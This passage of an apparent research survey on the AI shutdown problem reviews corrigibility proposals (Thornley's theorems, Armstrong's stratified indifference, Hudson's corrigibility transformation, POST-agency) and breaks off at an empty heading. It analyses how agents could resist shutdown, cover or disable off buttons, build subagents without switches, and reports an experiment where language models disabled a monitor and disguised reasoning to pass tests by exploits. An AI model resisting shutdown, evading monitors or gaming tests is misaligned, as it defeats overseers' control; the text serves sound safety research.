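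The post about hacks also describes a way out of the circle. If the designers forbid every action that changes the chance of a press, the remaining actions all leave that chance equal, and the two conditions can't conflict. But the designers then have to specify which actions count as preventing or causing a press. The post proves that any method that solves the shutdown problem must depend on this specification. If a method ignores it, the designers can see which action the method chooses first and classify that action as prevention. The method will still choose it, and so fail. The post calls this proof trivial. It leaves open whether an agent could learn what counts as prevention or would need a handwritten list.

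### Thornley's three theorems

Audere's proof starts from conditions about the button, while Thornley starts from general assumptions about preferences and asks which an agent must violate to leave the button alone. In the table below, a lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each, and a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions.

| Assumption | Meaning | Theorems |
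|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent values an action by predicting what it will choose next | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Tampering with the button makes no difference in itself | 1 |
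| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown are equally good | 3 |

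The First Theorem applies when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what will happen if the button is pressed or not. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

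Thornley's Second Theorem shows how hard it is for an agent with complete preferences to have no preference about when it shuts down. If such an agent prefers neither X to Y nor Y to X, it must be indifferent between them, so it prefers any improved version of X to Y. Thornley considers an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

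The Third Theorem adds an assumption about patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than 50 facts at the first and nothing at the second, and that an extra step with no discoveries is worth nothing to it. It must then prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first and shutting down right after, so it will give up 50 facts to delay its shutdown by one step. A more patient agent will give up more, and Thornley argues that an agent needs patience to be useful.

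Thornley says that Armstrong's compensated agents violate Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent finds 50 facts and then shuts down. If it could have found 101 more without the shutdown, compensation makes this trajectory worth 151. If it could have found only 10 more, the same trajectory is worth 60. Whether the agent prefers this trajectory to a fixed alternative worth 100 therefore depends on what else was available. Holtman's balancing term varies with the agent's prospects in the same way.

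Taylor's agent with a physical die satisfies all the assumptions about preferences, since it maximises an ordinary expected utility. The First Theorem doesn't apply to it because its situation doesn't match the theorem's setting. Among the cases where the button stays up, the agent values only those the die accounts for. If it makes a press less likely, the button stays up more often, but the die accounts for a smaller share of those cases. The two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing. The Second Theorem still holds, but the agent makes few distinctions for it to apply to, because it gives the same value to every trajectory in which the die lands blank.

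Without a die, causal indifference falls outside Thornley's framework, which assumes that an agent ranks actions by the lotteries it actually expects. A causally indifferent agent scores an action partly by what would happen if the button were in a position that may have no chance of occurring.

Thornley sees little hope in giving up Backward Induction or Better Chances, because an agent that can't think one step ahead or prefer better odds would be useless. To violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent would have to be trained to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that this aversion covers every method of tampering, including decoy buttons and misleading arguments, or that it would outweigh an unusually large reward.

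That leaves Completeness, which Thornley later chose to give up. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents also violate it if the vetoes are absolute, because when the two disagree about a pair of plans, neither plan replaces the other. Audere assumes for simplicity that an agent that doesn't prefer A to B prefers B, and concludes that the agent will give something up to influence the button. But an agent with incomplete preferences may prefer neither, and so have no reason to make that sacrifice.

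### Results from 2025 and 2026

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, report a new proof of Thornley's results under an assumption they call mutual preferential independence. Under this assumption, a person's preferences about the shutdown instruction don't depend on the task, and their preferences about the task don't depend on the instruction. Utility is then the sum of one part for the task and another for the instruction. If stopping always adds 5, an agent whose task is worth 10 will keep working when people tell it to stop, and one whose task is worth 3 will stop when nobody has asked. They avoid this by making the value of stopping depend on what the person has said, and by giving the instruction absolute priority over the task. This priority violates the Archimedean property, because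 no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of decision problems. The problems in this class have three features:

1. Shutting down earns a reward of zero forever.
2. The agent can tamper with its rewards, replacing all later ones with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
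3. Some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward.

The result depends mostly on these features. Suppose the largest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 2.1, and each later step counts for 0.9 of the step before. An honest agent can collect at most 10, while one that spends its first step tampering collects 18.9 even if it earns nothing during that step. Because shutdown always earns zero, the result doesn't cover compensation that varies with the agent's prospects. It also doesn't rule out every design that gives outcomes a single score, since Nayebi's own solution combines five separate goals, ranked by priority, in a weighted sum.

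Thorstad accepts Thornley's First Theorem but disputes what it shows about catastrophic risk. Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person can request shutdown. An agent that would otherwise rather keep running may then prefer that the button be pressed, because the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. If the agent also cares about human wishes, it will object to tampering with the button after a request, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

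This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem alone to predict that agents will resist shutdown. But it doesn't make an agent indifferent to shutdown, because an agent that treats a shutdown request as a warning has a reason to want the button pressed. Thorstad accepts this and drops the requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown. The safety of such an agent then depends on how much weight it gives to what people tell it.

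## Measuring against a reference point the agent cannot move

An agent has a reason to interfere with its off button when doing so changes the weight each goal gets. The weights can instead depend on something the agent can't influence, which removes the need to imagine an outside intervention setting the button. Armstrong based the weights on what people would have decided if the agent had done nothing. Later proposals used the answer to a hard calculation, and the value of an option to refuse shutdown that the agent has but doesn't use.

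### Armstrong's lottery

An agent that is indifferent between a press that works and a press that fails has to plan for people who try again or panic when the button fails. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, instead wanted the agent to be indifferent between people choosing to press and choosing not to. The obstacle was "managing the news", which he illustrated with a lottery.

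People will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can force their decision either way. It also holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the agent waits for people to decide, then uses the prize to raise U_N to 1 if nobody pressed the button, or U_S to 1 if somebody did. If the ticket loses, U_N stays at 0 and U_S at 0.5. The agent's expected utility is therefore 0.1 if nobody presses the button and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if somebody does, so without a correction it would force a press.

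Ordinary compensation sets the value of a press equal to E[U_N | no press], which is 0.1 if the agent doesn't interfere with people's decision about the button. But the agent can rig that decision so that the button stays unpressed exactly when the ticket wins. An unpressed button then implies a win, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 1, and compensation raises the value of a press to 1 as well. Keeping both weights at their original 0.5 doesn't remove the incentive to rig the decision, because rigging it still scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.325 for not interfering.

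Armstrong argues that a harmless action could produce the same final figures. Suppose an action raised U_N to 1 for certain and left U_S at 0.5, while an unrelated process cut the chance that the button stays unpressed to 0.1. The agent should take that action. In the lottery, however, the figures come from two separate changes to whether the button is pressed. When the ticket loses, which is likely, rigging turns some non-presses into presses, and when the ticket wins, rigging does the reverse. A correction based only on the overall chance of a press cancels the net change, but it should cancel each change separately.

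### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's solution sorts cases by what people would have done if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. Where they would have left the button alone, only U_N counts. Where they would have pressed it, only U_S counts. This holds whatever people do in reality. The score of an action a is

P(no press | default) × E₁[U_N | a] + P(press | default) × E₂[U_S | a].

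To calculate E₁, we suppose that the agent takes the default action and nobody presses the button. We work out what this implies about everything the agent's action can't affect. We then keep those background facts, replace the default action with a, and predict what follows. We calculate E₂ the same way, except that we start by supposing that the agent takes the default action and somebody presses the button.

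| Ticket | People's decision under the default | Probability | Goal that counts | Value if left alone | Value if rigged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | No press | 0.05 | U_N | 1 | 1 |
| Wins | Press | 0.05 | U_S | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loses | No press | 0.45 | U_N | 0 | 0 |
| Loses | Press | 0.45 | U_S | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leaving the decision alone scores 0.325 and rigging it scores 0.3. The difference comes from the second row, where people would have pressed the button, so U_S counts, but rigging keeps it from being pressed and the agent uses its prize for U_N. The agent would take the harmless action, which still scores 0.75.

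This agent also uses better odds of shutdown than the causally indifferent one. If there is a 0.99 probability that a person would press the button even if the agent were idle, the agent gives U_S a weight of 0.99 and prepares for shutdown. In the Northland problem, where winnings count equally under both goals, the formula gives the same scores as ordinary expected utility, so the agent bets sensibly. Like Holtman's agent, it gives up weak indifference instead.

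### Ignoring a real shutdown signal

Armstrong says the agent is not reflectively stable. It scores its plans by the decision people would have made under the default, but after the real decision it pursues the goal they actually chose. In the second row of the table, the rigged agent loses half a unit because its later self follows the real decision. If it could rewrite that later self to follow the hypothetical one, its score would return to 0.325. So it has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism through which people choose, as long as it can find out what they would have chosen. Armstrong says compensation could make the agent stable, but doesn't develop the idea.

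Taylor pointed out in the comments that people would be unlikely to shut down an AI that did nothing, but supposed that some are impatient enough to do so. On her reading, the agent tries to learn whether its operators are patient or impatient, and shuts down only if they are impatient. Their reactions to its real behaviour matter only as evidence of their patience, so it will sometimes ignore the shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed with this reading.

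This is a serious fault in an off button. Suppose nobody would press the button of an idle agent, but this agent's work alarms people enough that they press it with probability 0.3. U_N is 10 if the agent keeps running and 0 if it stops, and covering the button lowers U_N by 1. Because nobody would press an idle agent's button, U_N gets all the weight, so leaving the button alone scores 7 and covering it scores 9. The agent covers the button, as the paperclip maximiser did. If it can rewrite itself to ignore the press without lowering U_N, it scores 10. The people it ignores may then try other ways to stop it, and the agent has a reason to prepare for those too.

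The choice of default determines which button presses the agent respects. If the default were a cautious version of the agent's usual work, the agent would respect a press that the cautious work would have provoked, but not one provoked by something worse. *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests replacing the default action with another cause that would have prevented anyone from turning the AI on. The agent then doesn't have to reason about an action it won't take, but people would have even less reason to press the button if the AI had never run.

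### A counterfactual about the agent's own action

Stratified indifference avoids the causal counterfactual about the button, as Taylor wanted, but it needs one about the agent's own action, which is harder to calculate. An earlier version of the proposal, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, also needs a counterfactual, although it says it needs none. It sorts cases by the values the two goals would end up with under the default, and also arrives at 0.3, but it has to carry background facts from one action over to another, which is the counterfactual step.

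Armstrong ran into the difficulty in *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, using two yes-or-no quantities that agree 75% of the time. Suppose these are whether the agent acts and whether people press the button. If one random disturbance determines whether the two agree, whatever the agent does, then people who wouldn't press if the agent were idle would certainly press if it acted. But the 75% figure would also fit a population in which half press exactly when the agent acts, a quarter always press and a quarter never do. In that case the probability is only two thirds, since one in three of the people who leave an idle agent alone never presses.

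Both models give the same chance of a press for each action, and no experiment can tell them apart, because nobody can watch the same people react both to an agent that acted and to one that didn't. Armstrong's solution requires a model in which every quantity is a fixed function of its causes, with all the randomness in background variables. Such a model determines how the same people would have reacted to the other action, but the answer depends on which model the designers chose. By contrast, designers can use Taylor's die to measure the average effect of holding the button up.

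Whether an action looks like interference can depend on the choice of model. In *The non-indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, one coin determines which goal people choose and another determines which goal is worth 1 and which 0. Under the default, the chosen goal is always the worthless one. If the agent's action reverses the second coin's result, it makes the chosen goal valuable and scores 1, but if it reverses the first coin's result, it only changes what people choose and scores 0. Armstrong worked through the case where the agent reverses the second coin. He thought the behaviour sensible, since it amounts to waiting for people's choice and then serving it, but said it didn't seem to fit within indifference.

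Stratified indifference therefore gives sensible odds and protects against managed news, but its counterfactual is less testable. That tradeoff might be acceptable if the agent's task were to discover a settled human preference. It seems a bad one for shutdown, because people press an off button mostly in response to what the agent does.

### An off-switch tied to a calculation

*A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to* replaces the rare physical event with a mathematical fact. Before each run, a program draws a random whole number x between 0 and 10¹⁰⁰ and scrambles it into another number, y. Recovering x from y takes a powerful computer 0.1 seconds. The program erases x and gives y to both the agent and the off-switch. When somebody presses the switch, the switch's computer recovers x. If x is 0, nothing happens; otherwise, the switch terminates the agent.

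The agent's utility is U_N if x is 0. Otherwise it is α/(1 + n), where α is a tiny positive number and n is the number of times the agent has done anything. No action can change x, so the agent can only find out which case applies. If it finds that x isn't 0, it does best by doing nothing. The design relies on the agent not checking x. As long as it doesn't check, it acts as if x were 0 and the switch broken, and has no reason to guard the switch.

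For this to work, α has to be extremely small. Checking whether x is 0 gains the agent almost α, because x is almost certainly not 0. The time the check takes matters only if x is 0, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If 0.1 seconds of computing lowers U_N by 0.01, α has to be below about 10⁻¹⁰². If the programmers set α too high, the agent checks and then sits idle, so they can reduce α and try again. A commenter noticed that the agent could also check by scrambling 0 and seeing whether the result is y, so scrambling has to be slow too.

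Armstrong liked the use of a logical fact but objected to relying on computing costs, because that approach fails if the agent can change U_N only slightly. He would have made utility constant whenever x isn't 0, so that the agent would gain nothing by checking x. He granted, though, that if the agent does find out the value of x, the α term gives it a reason to stop.

Armstrong also pointed out that the agent could build a subagent to protect it from interference and then go to sleep, keeping n low. The author proposed counting the time until the agent terminates itself instead of counting its actions. Armstrong replied that an agent nearly certain that x isn't 0 could build a subagent that pursues U_N and then terminate itself, collecting part of α while the subagent kept working in case x was 0. The author's next version gave no credit under U_N to an agent that had terminated itself.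 That removes the reward for terminating early, but an agent that keeps running can still build a subagent without a switch, which would keep working after somebody shut down the original agent.

The author conceded that both of Taylor's problems recur, since the agent treats the switch as broken. To limit the agent's motive to prevent resistance, the author suggested locking a willing overseer in a sealed control room with the button for minutes or hours. The overseer could watch the agent but not leave or contact anyone, and nobody else would see what the agent was doing. The author later added that the post no longer deserved attention.

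### Hudson's option to refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent a real way to refuse shutdown, then rewards the agent for not using it. Each action specifies what the agent does and whether it will accept an update that arrives during the action. An update is any change to the agent's goal that people request through a designated channel, such as shutdown. Pressing the shutdown button is therefore, in effect, only a request that the agent stop.

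The agent's reward for an action is

(predicted total of U_N if it takes the action and refuses updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The prediction also assumes that the agent will go on pursuing U_N afterwards. The agent is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the reward for its current action, and it receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Nothing the action does can then change the prediction.

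In Hudson's illustration, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10, the tile triggers a request with probability 0.9, and a detour to the button lowers the total by 1.

| Action | Expected U_N | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the disabling button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
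| Press the disabling button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 1 | 10 + δ |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown for any δ above zero. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson's main theorem covers "basic" goals, under which it doesn't matter in itself which goal the agent has. It shows that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that guaranteeing the agent would keep its goal through designated updates never changes which actions are best. It also shows that the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursued that goal directly, but only up to the first update request. This second result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, apart from some chance that an update doesn't happen.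 Further results show that the agent will let people interrupt it partway through an action, and that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal when the agent is sure to keep its goal.

### News, bets and resistance

Hudson's agent gains nothing by managing the news, because it predicts what happens if it refuses, and choosing to refuse doesn't make a project more likely to succeed. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's informal account of the method, stresses that refusal is an action the agent can actually take, so training can test the predictions. Testing them requires the agent to refuse some requests during training. These refusals serve the same purpose as Taylor's rare die rolls, and Hudson conjectures that their frequency could fall to zero over time.

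This depends on causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice would cause, not what the choice is evidence of. A commenter objected that language models can reason by other decision theories. Hudson expects training to select against these by default and would otherwise train against them explicitly, but doubts that this would be robust.

Refusal also has to be reliable. If it fails 1% of the time in the grid example, going straight to the target has a predicted value of 9.91, and the agent will press the disabling button whenever the detour lowers its total by less than 0.09. Hudson suggests also conditioning the prediction on the refusal having worked, which adds little information because refusal is so likely to work. An action that prevents requests without lowering the agent's total remains as good as any other, so Hudson says that disrupting the channel must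 lower the total at least slightly. If dismantling the button yields one more paperclip, the agent will therefore dismantle it.

The design makes the agent misjudge bets on whether it will shut down. Suppose a shutdown request is 99% likely and a bet pays 2 if the agent is still running afterwards but loses 1 if it has stopped. The agent will accept the request, so the bet is worth −0.97. But its reward is calculated as if it refuses, so it values the bet at 2 and takes it. It will also invest in factories that it will be shut down too soon to run. If the bet is instead on whether people *send* the request, refusing doesn't affect the result, and the agent correctly declines. In Audere's terms, the design gives up sane bets about shutdown and weak indifference about the request.

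Taylor's second problem also returns, unless people would tolerate a refusal. If they would destroy an agent that refuses the request, the agent will give up some U_N to persuade them beforehand not to, even though it would have accepted the request. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the agent loses nothing by refusing. Hudson acknowledges that the agent still has a reason to resist undesignated channels, and hopes to weaken that reason by having the agent expect people to try the designated ones first. That expectation helps little here, because the agent is predicting what happens after it has refused the designated channels.

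An extended version for successors lets the agent refuse updates to all the agents it creates. It also penalises any action that creates an agent without the same property, by more than the agent could gain. Hudson proves that this works if the designers know which actions to penalise, but has no general definition of creating an agent. This matters for the stop signal in heavy machinery, because the machines may not count as agents. If they don't, the prediction assumes no shutdown and the signal only lowers U_N, so the agent leaves the signal out.

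### The experiments

Hudson first trained small neural networks on a grid with two tiles that each triggered shutdown 90% of the time. Only one tile was a designated channel, and each had a button that disabled it. The agents were meant to disable only the undesignated tile. With the designated tile active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, or 92% if the undesignated tile was already off. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button for the designated tile in 62% and 80% of runs.

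One alternative gave agents a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the target. In theory, those agents should have kept stepping back onto the tile until it shut them down, but they accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs. All the agents had begun by practising actions that refused shutdown, so the low rate is probably due more to how little these agents learned in 1,024 episodes than to the reward itself.

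In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents refused about 95%. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted nearly as many when fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided supervised fruit, and so avoided the updates.

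The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test on three language models. Each received 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read the model's reasoning and would block the code if it detected the exploit. When Hudson told the models to pass without getting caught and offered a command that disabled the monitor, they used the command in 73% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. Under a prompt describing the transformed goal, the average fell to 1%. Attempts by the models to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, though nearly all of these attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

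This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73% to 1% may show only that the models followed that instruction. The test did not compute a predicted reward or train a model on one, and Hudson leaves that to further experiments.

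## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

An indifferent agent values running and stopping exactly equally, so its designers need a correction that keeps the two equal as its prospects change. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that needs no such correction, because no improvement to either option makes it prefer one to the other. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, the possible solution that Thornley's earlier theorems had not ruled out.

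### Incomplete preferences

Someone in an ice cream shop may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and pick one at random. The same person always picks mint choc chip over plain mint, but may still pick at random between mint choc chip and pistachio. If pistachio and mint were exactly tied, adding the chips would make the person pick mint choc chip over pistachio every time. No set of scores fits the person's choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint choc chip scores higher than plain mint.

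Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. If it would still lack a preference after one of the two was improved, it has a preferential gap between X and Y, and its preferences are incomplete.

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. If it cares about paperclips, it always chooses six paperclips over five when shutdown comes at the same time, but it chooses at random between five paperclips in a short trajectory and a million in a long one. This lack of preference is harder to shift than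 that of a person with no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, who might prefer pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

POST is meant as a third line of defence. Developers will first try to make agents want what people want, and then try to give them a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both targets depend on complicated human preferences. For example, staying on by deceiving the user counts as resisting shutdown, but staying on by satisfying the user does not. POST only requires agents to choose randomly between trajectories of different lengths, so Thornley expects it to be easier to train, even into an agent whose other preferences have gone wrong.

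Benavoli and colleagues also use incomplete preferences. Their machine's payoff is the realisation of a person's preferences, so it has a reason to stop when that person wants it to, whereas a POST-agent has no preference about stopping.

### From POST to Neutrality

POST applies to preferences between trajectories that the agent is certain to get. If an agent saw resisting shutdown as choosing a long trajectory and allowing shutdown as choosing a short one, then under POST the agent would choose between them at random and would sometimes resist.

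Thornley replies that a competent agent never sees the choice this way, because it never rules out any trajectory length. Suppose an agent gave zero probability to shutting down at the next step. If it updates by conditioning on evidence, no observation could raise that probability, and it might bet everything it had against shutting down then, even with nothing to gain. A competent agent will therefore give early shutdown some probability whichever option it chooses, perhaps 1% if it resists and 99% if it allows shutdown. Both options are lotteries over the same set of lengths, and POST alone doesn't settle how to choose between them.

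The first step is to extend POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same set of possible lengths. Developers could train agents to have this property directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST. The hard case is two lotteries that share only some lengths. Each row of the table is a lottery with three equally likely outcomes, written as dollars earned and timesteps before shutdown.

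| Prospect | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, 1 step | $3, 1 step | $3, 1 step |
| B | $2, 1 step | $2, 1 step | $5, 2 steps |
| C | $1, 1 step | $4, 2 steps | $4, 2 steps |
| D | $3, 2 steps | $3, 2 steps | $3, 2 steps |
| E | $5, 1 step | $2, 2 steps | $2, 2 steps |
| F | $4, 1 step | $4, 1 step | $1, 2 steps |

A POST-agent prefers A's outcome to B's in the first two columns and has no preference in the third. If that were enough for it to prefer A to B, it would also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, because each lottery has the same advantage over the next. Its preferences would then be cyclic. Thornley assumes that if an agent has any preferences between lotteries that only partly share their lengths, it has them in clear cases like these. An agent without cyclic preferences therefore has no preferences between any such lotteries. With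 more columns, the same proof works even if a case counts as clear only when one lottery is better in 99% of outcomes.

Thornley expects that a competent agent with no preference between several prospects won't pay to make some of them more likely. For example, suppose an ice cream shop offers a customer a free cone and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, so Thornley expects them to refuse if the server offers to bias it for a dollar.

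Ordinary training should encourage agents not to use resources to influence which of two options they get when they have no preference between them. An agent that fetches coffee can pick at random between two identical cups, and there is no need to train it out of doing so. If it pays the barista extra of its user's money to get the right-hand cup, the user will object, and training will discourage the payment.

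Together these conditions imply Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up something it values to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, if two options leave the same lengths possible, the agent always chooses the first when it likes the first at least as much as the second given each length, and more given at least one length.

### Allow or Resist

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and realises that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes 1 paperclip and probably stops. If it resists, it loses that paperclip but will probably run for another step, in which it can make 2.

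| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allow gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes after one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes after two, so the agent always chooses Allow.

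This resembles the mistake of Thorstad's tax dodger. In a similar example from the philosopher James Joyce, a car owner refuses to pay a shady character $10 for protection, which makes it much more likely that someone will smash the windscreen.

Thornley answers that the car's owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for 2 paperclips in two steps over 1 paperclip in one step, because these trajectories have different lengths. This answer shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but it doesn't help a user who wanted as many paperclips as possible.

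The general result assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is some way of allowing it that the agent likes at least as much given each length of time before shutdown, and more given some length. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. The result also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Whenever both assumptions hold, the agent doesn't resist shutdown. A parallel argument shows that it won't spend resources on getting itself shut down either.

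### When resistance is free

The assumption that resisting shutdown uses resources fails if blocking the button is part of the best way to do the work. In Thornley's example, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. The agent uses no resources to resist shutdown, and it would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. This should work for a single factory, but an agent with much larger projects could block many buttons. Neutrality gives the agent no reason to avoid this. If building a few metres away would mean one fewer paperclip however long the agent runs before shutdown, Neutrality requires it to build on the button.

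A similar problem arises if the agent creates successors that aren't neutral. Thornley points out that an artificial agent can easily make perfect copies of itself, which will also be neutral. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, and the helper might not share the agent's goals. People would also find it easier to watch for an agent training new agents than for every form of resistance.

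The heavy machinery example doesn't involve a copy, though. Including the stop signal loses the agent 1 unit of U_N no matter when it is shut down. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to leave the signal out, and the machines keep running after the agent has stopped. Neutrality would also require the agent to drop its own shutdown routine if keeping it used up anything of value. When a reader asked how to stop such an agent from preferring helpers that resist shutdown, Thornley agreed that preventing this is hard, but added that the agent at least wouldn't give up anything to build them in secret.

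Thornley calls another exception Evidence of Power. Allow is the same as before. If the agent resists and is still running after the first step, it takes this as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting therefore gives 0 paperclips instead of 1 given a short trajectory, but 10 instead of 3 given a long one. Neither option is better at both lengths, so Neutrality permits the agent to resist.

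Thornley gives four reasons not to expect much trouble from this:

1. An agent that allows shutdown and is still running also gets good news, because people are apparently willing to let it pursue its goals. Thornley expects agents to be less sure of people's cooperation than of their own power, so this news should usually matter more.
2. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is better evidence of power than surviving after a strong one. If a feeble attempt followed by survival suggests 11 paperclips, the agent prefers it to the strong attempt. In Thornley's figures, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long trajectory only from 0.1 to 0.1001.
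3. As the agent learns how powerful it is and how people behave, survival tells it less, but resisting still uses up resources.
4. People can make resistance more costly. They could train an aversion to it, which would help even if it were weak and patchy, or promise not to trade with agents that resist.

The first two are predictions about what agents will believe. The fourth depends on how much the agent stands to gain from the evidence, and a weak aversion won't outweigh a large gain.

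### Neutrality+

Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can either exploit an opportunity now, which earns $1 at the first step and nothing later, or invest, which earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes after one step, and investing is better if it comes after two. Neutrality doesn't determine which to choose, even when the agent has a 99% chance of running for both steps.

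Neutrality+ settles such choices by adding up the values. For an option X, let X₁ be what the agent expects from X given a trajectory of length 1, X₂ what it expects given length 2, and so on. The agent chooses the option with the highest

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ),

where each u is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. Exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The probability of each length doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

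The sum is meaningful only if the utility functions share a unit. An agent's preferences between trajectories of length 1 don't determine how much a dollar in those trajectories should count relative to a dollar in a trajectory of length 2, and POST rules out comparing the two directly. Thornley avoids this problem by using mixed lotteries, a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Each lottery below gives a 50% chance of each length.

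| | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $1 | $0 |
| Late | $0 | $1 |

Both lotteries cover the same lengths, so the agent can compare them. If developers train it to be indifferent between Early and Late, a dollar in a short trajectory counts as much as a dollar in a long one. To ensure that this is indifference and not a gap, they also train the agent to always choose Early when its prize rises to $2. Thornley proves that a single pair of lotteries fixes the scale for all other choices between those two lengths.

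The same method can give some lengths more weight. If an extra dollar in a short trajectory counts the same as 50 cents in a long one, the agent behaves as though short trajectories were half as likely. The scales play the same role as q in Taylor's formula. The agent behaves as if the chance of each length were fixed, although it can have accurate beliefs about the real chances and how to change them.

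The proof that Neutrality leads to Neutrality+ moves value between trajectory lengths in small steps. In the example, investing is worth 0 on the short trajectory and 3 on the long one, while exploiting is worth 1 on both. A third option is worth 0 on the short trajectory and 2.5 on the long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to this option, because investing is no worse on the short trajectory and better on the long one. The agent is indifferent to moving 1.25 units of the third option's value from the long trajectory to the short one, which makes it worth 1.25 on both. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers that result to exploiting. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer investing to exploiting.

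Once deployed, the agent will have complete preferences in practice, because every choice it faces is between lotteries over the same trajectory lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks all of those. Incompleteness matters during training, where the agent chooses between trajectories of definite and different lengths.

Neutrality+ is a direct candidate answer to Taylor's question. It conditions on trajectory length, without intervening on the button or using a rare event to imitate an intervention. It also avoids the problem of balancing U_N against U_S, which arises in the naive utility mixing that Arbital criticised, because a POST-agent's trajectory ends after a press and leaves it no second goal to pursue. But like naive mixing, it still multiplies ordinary conditional expectations by fixed weights.

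### Bets and managed news

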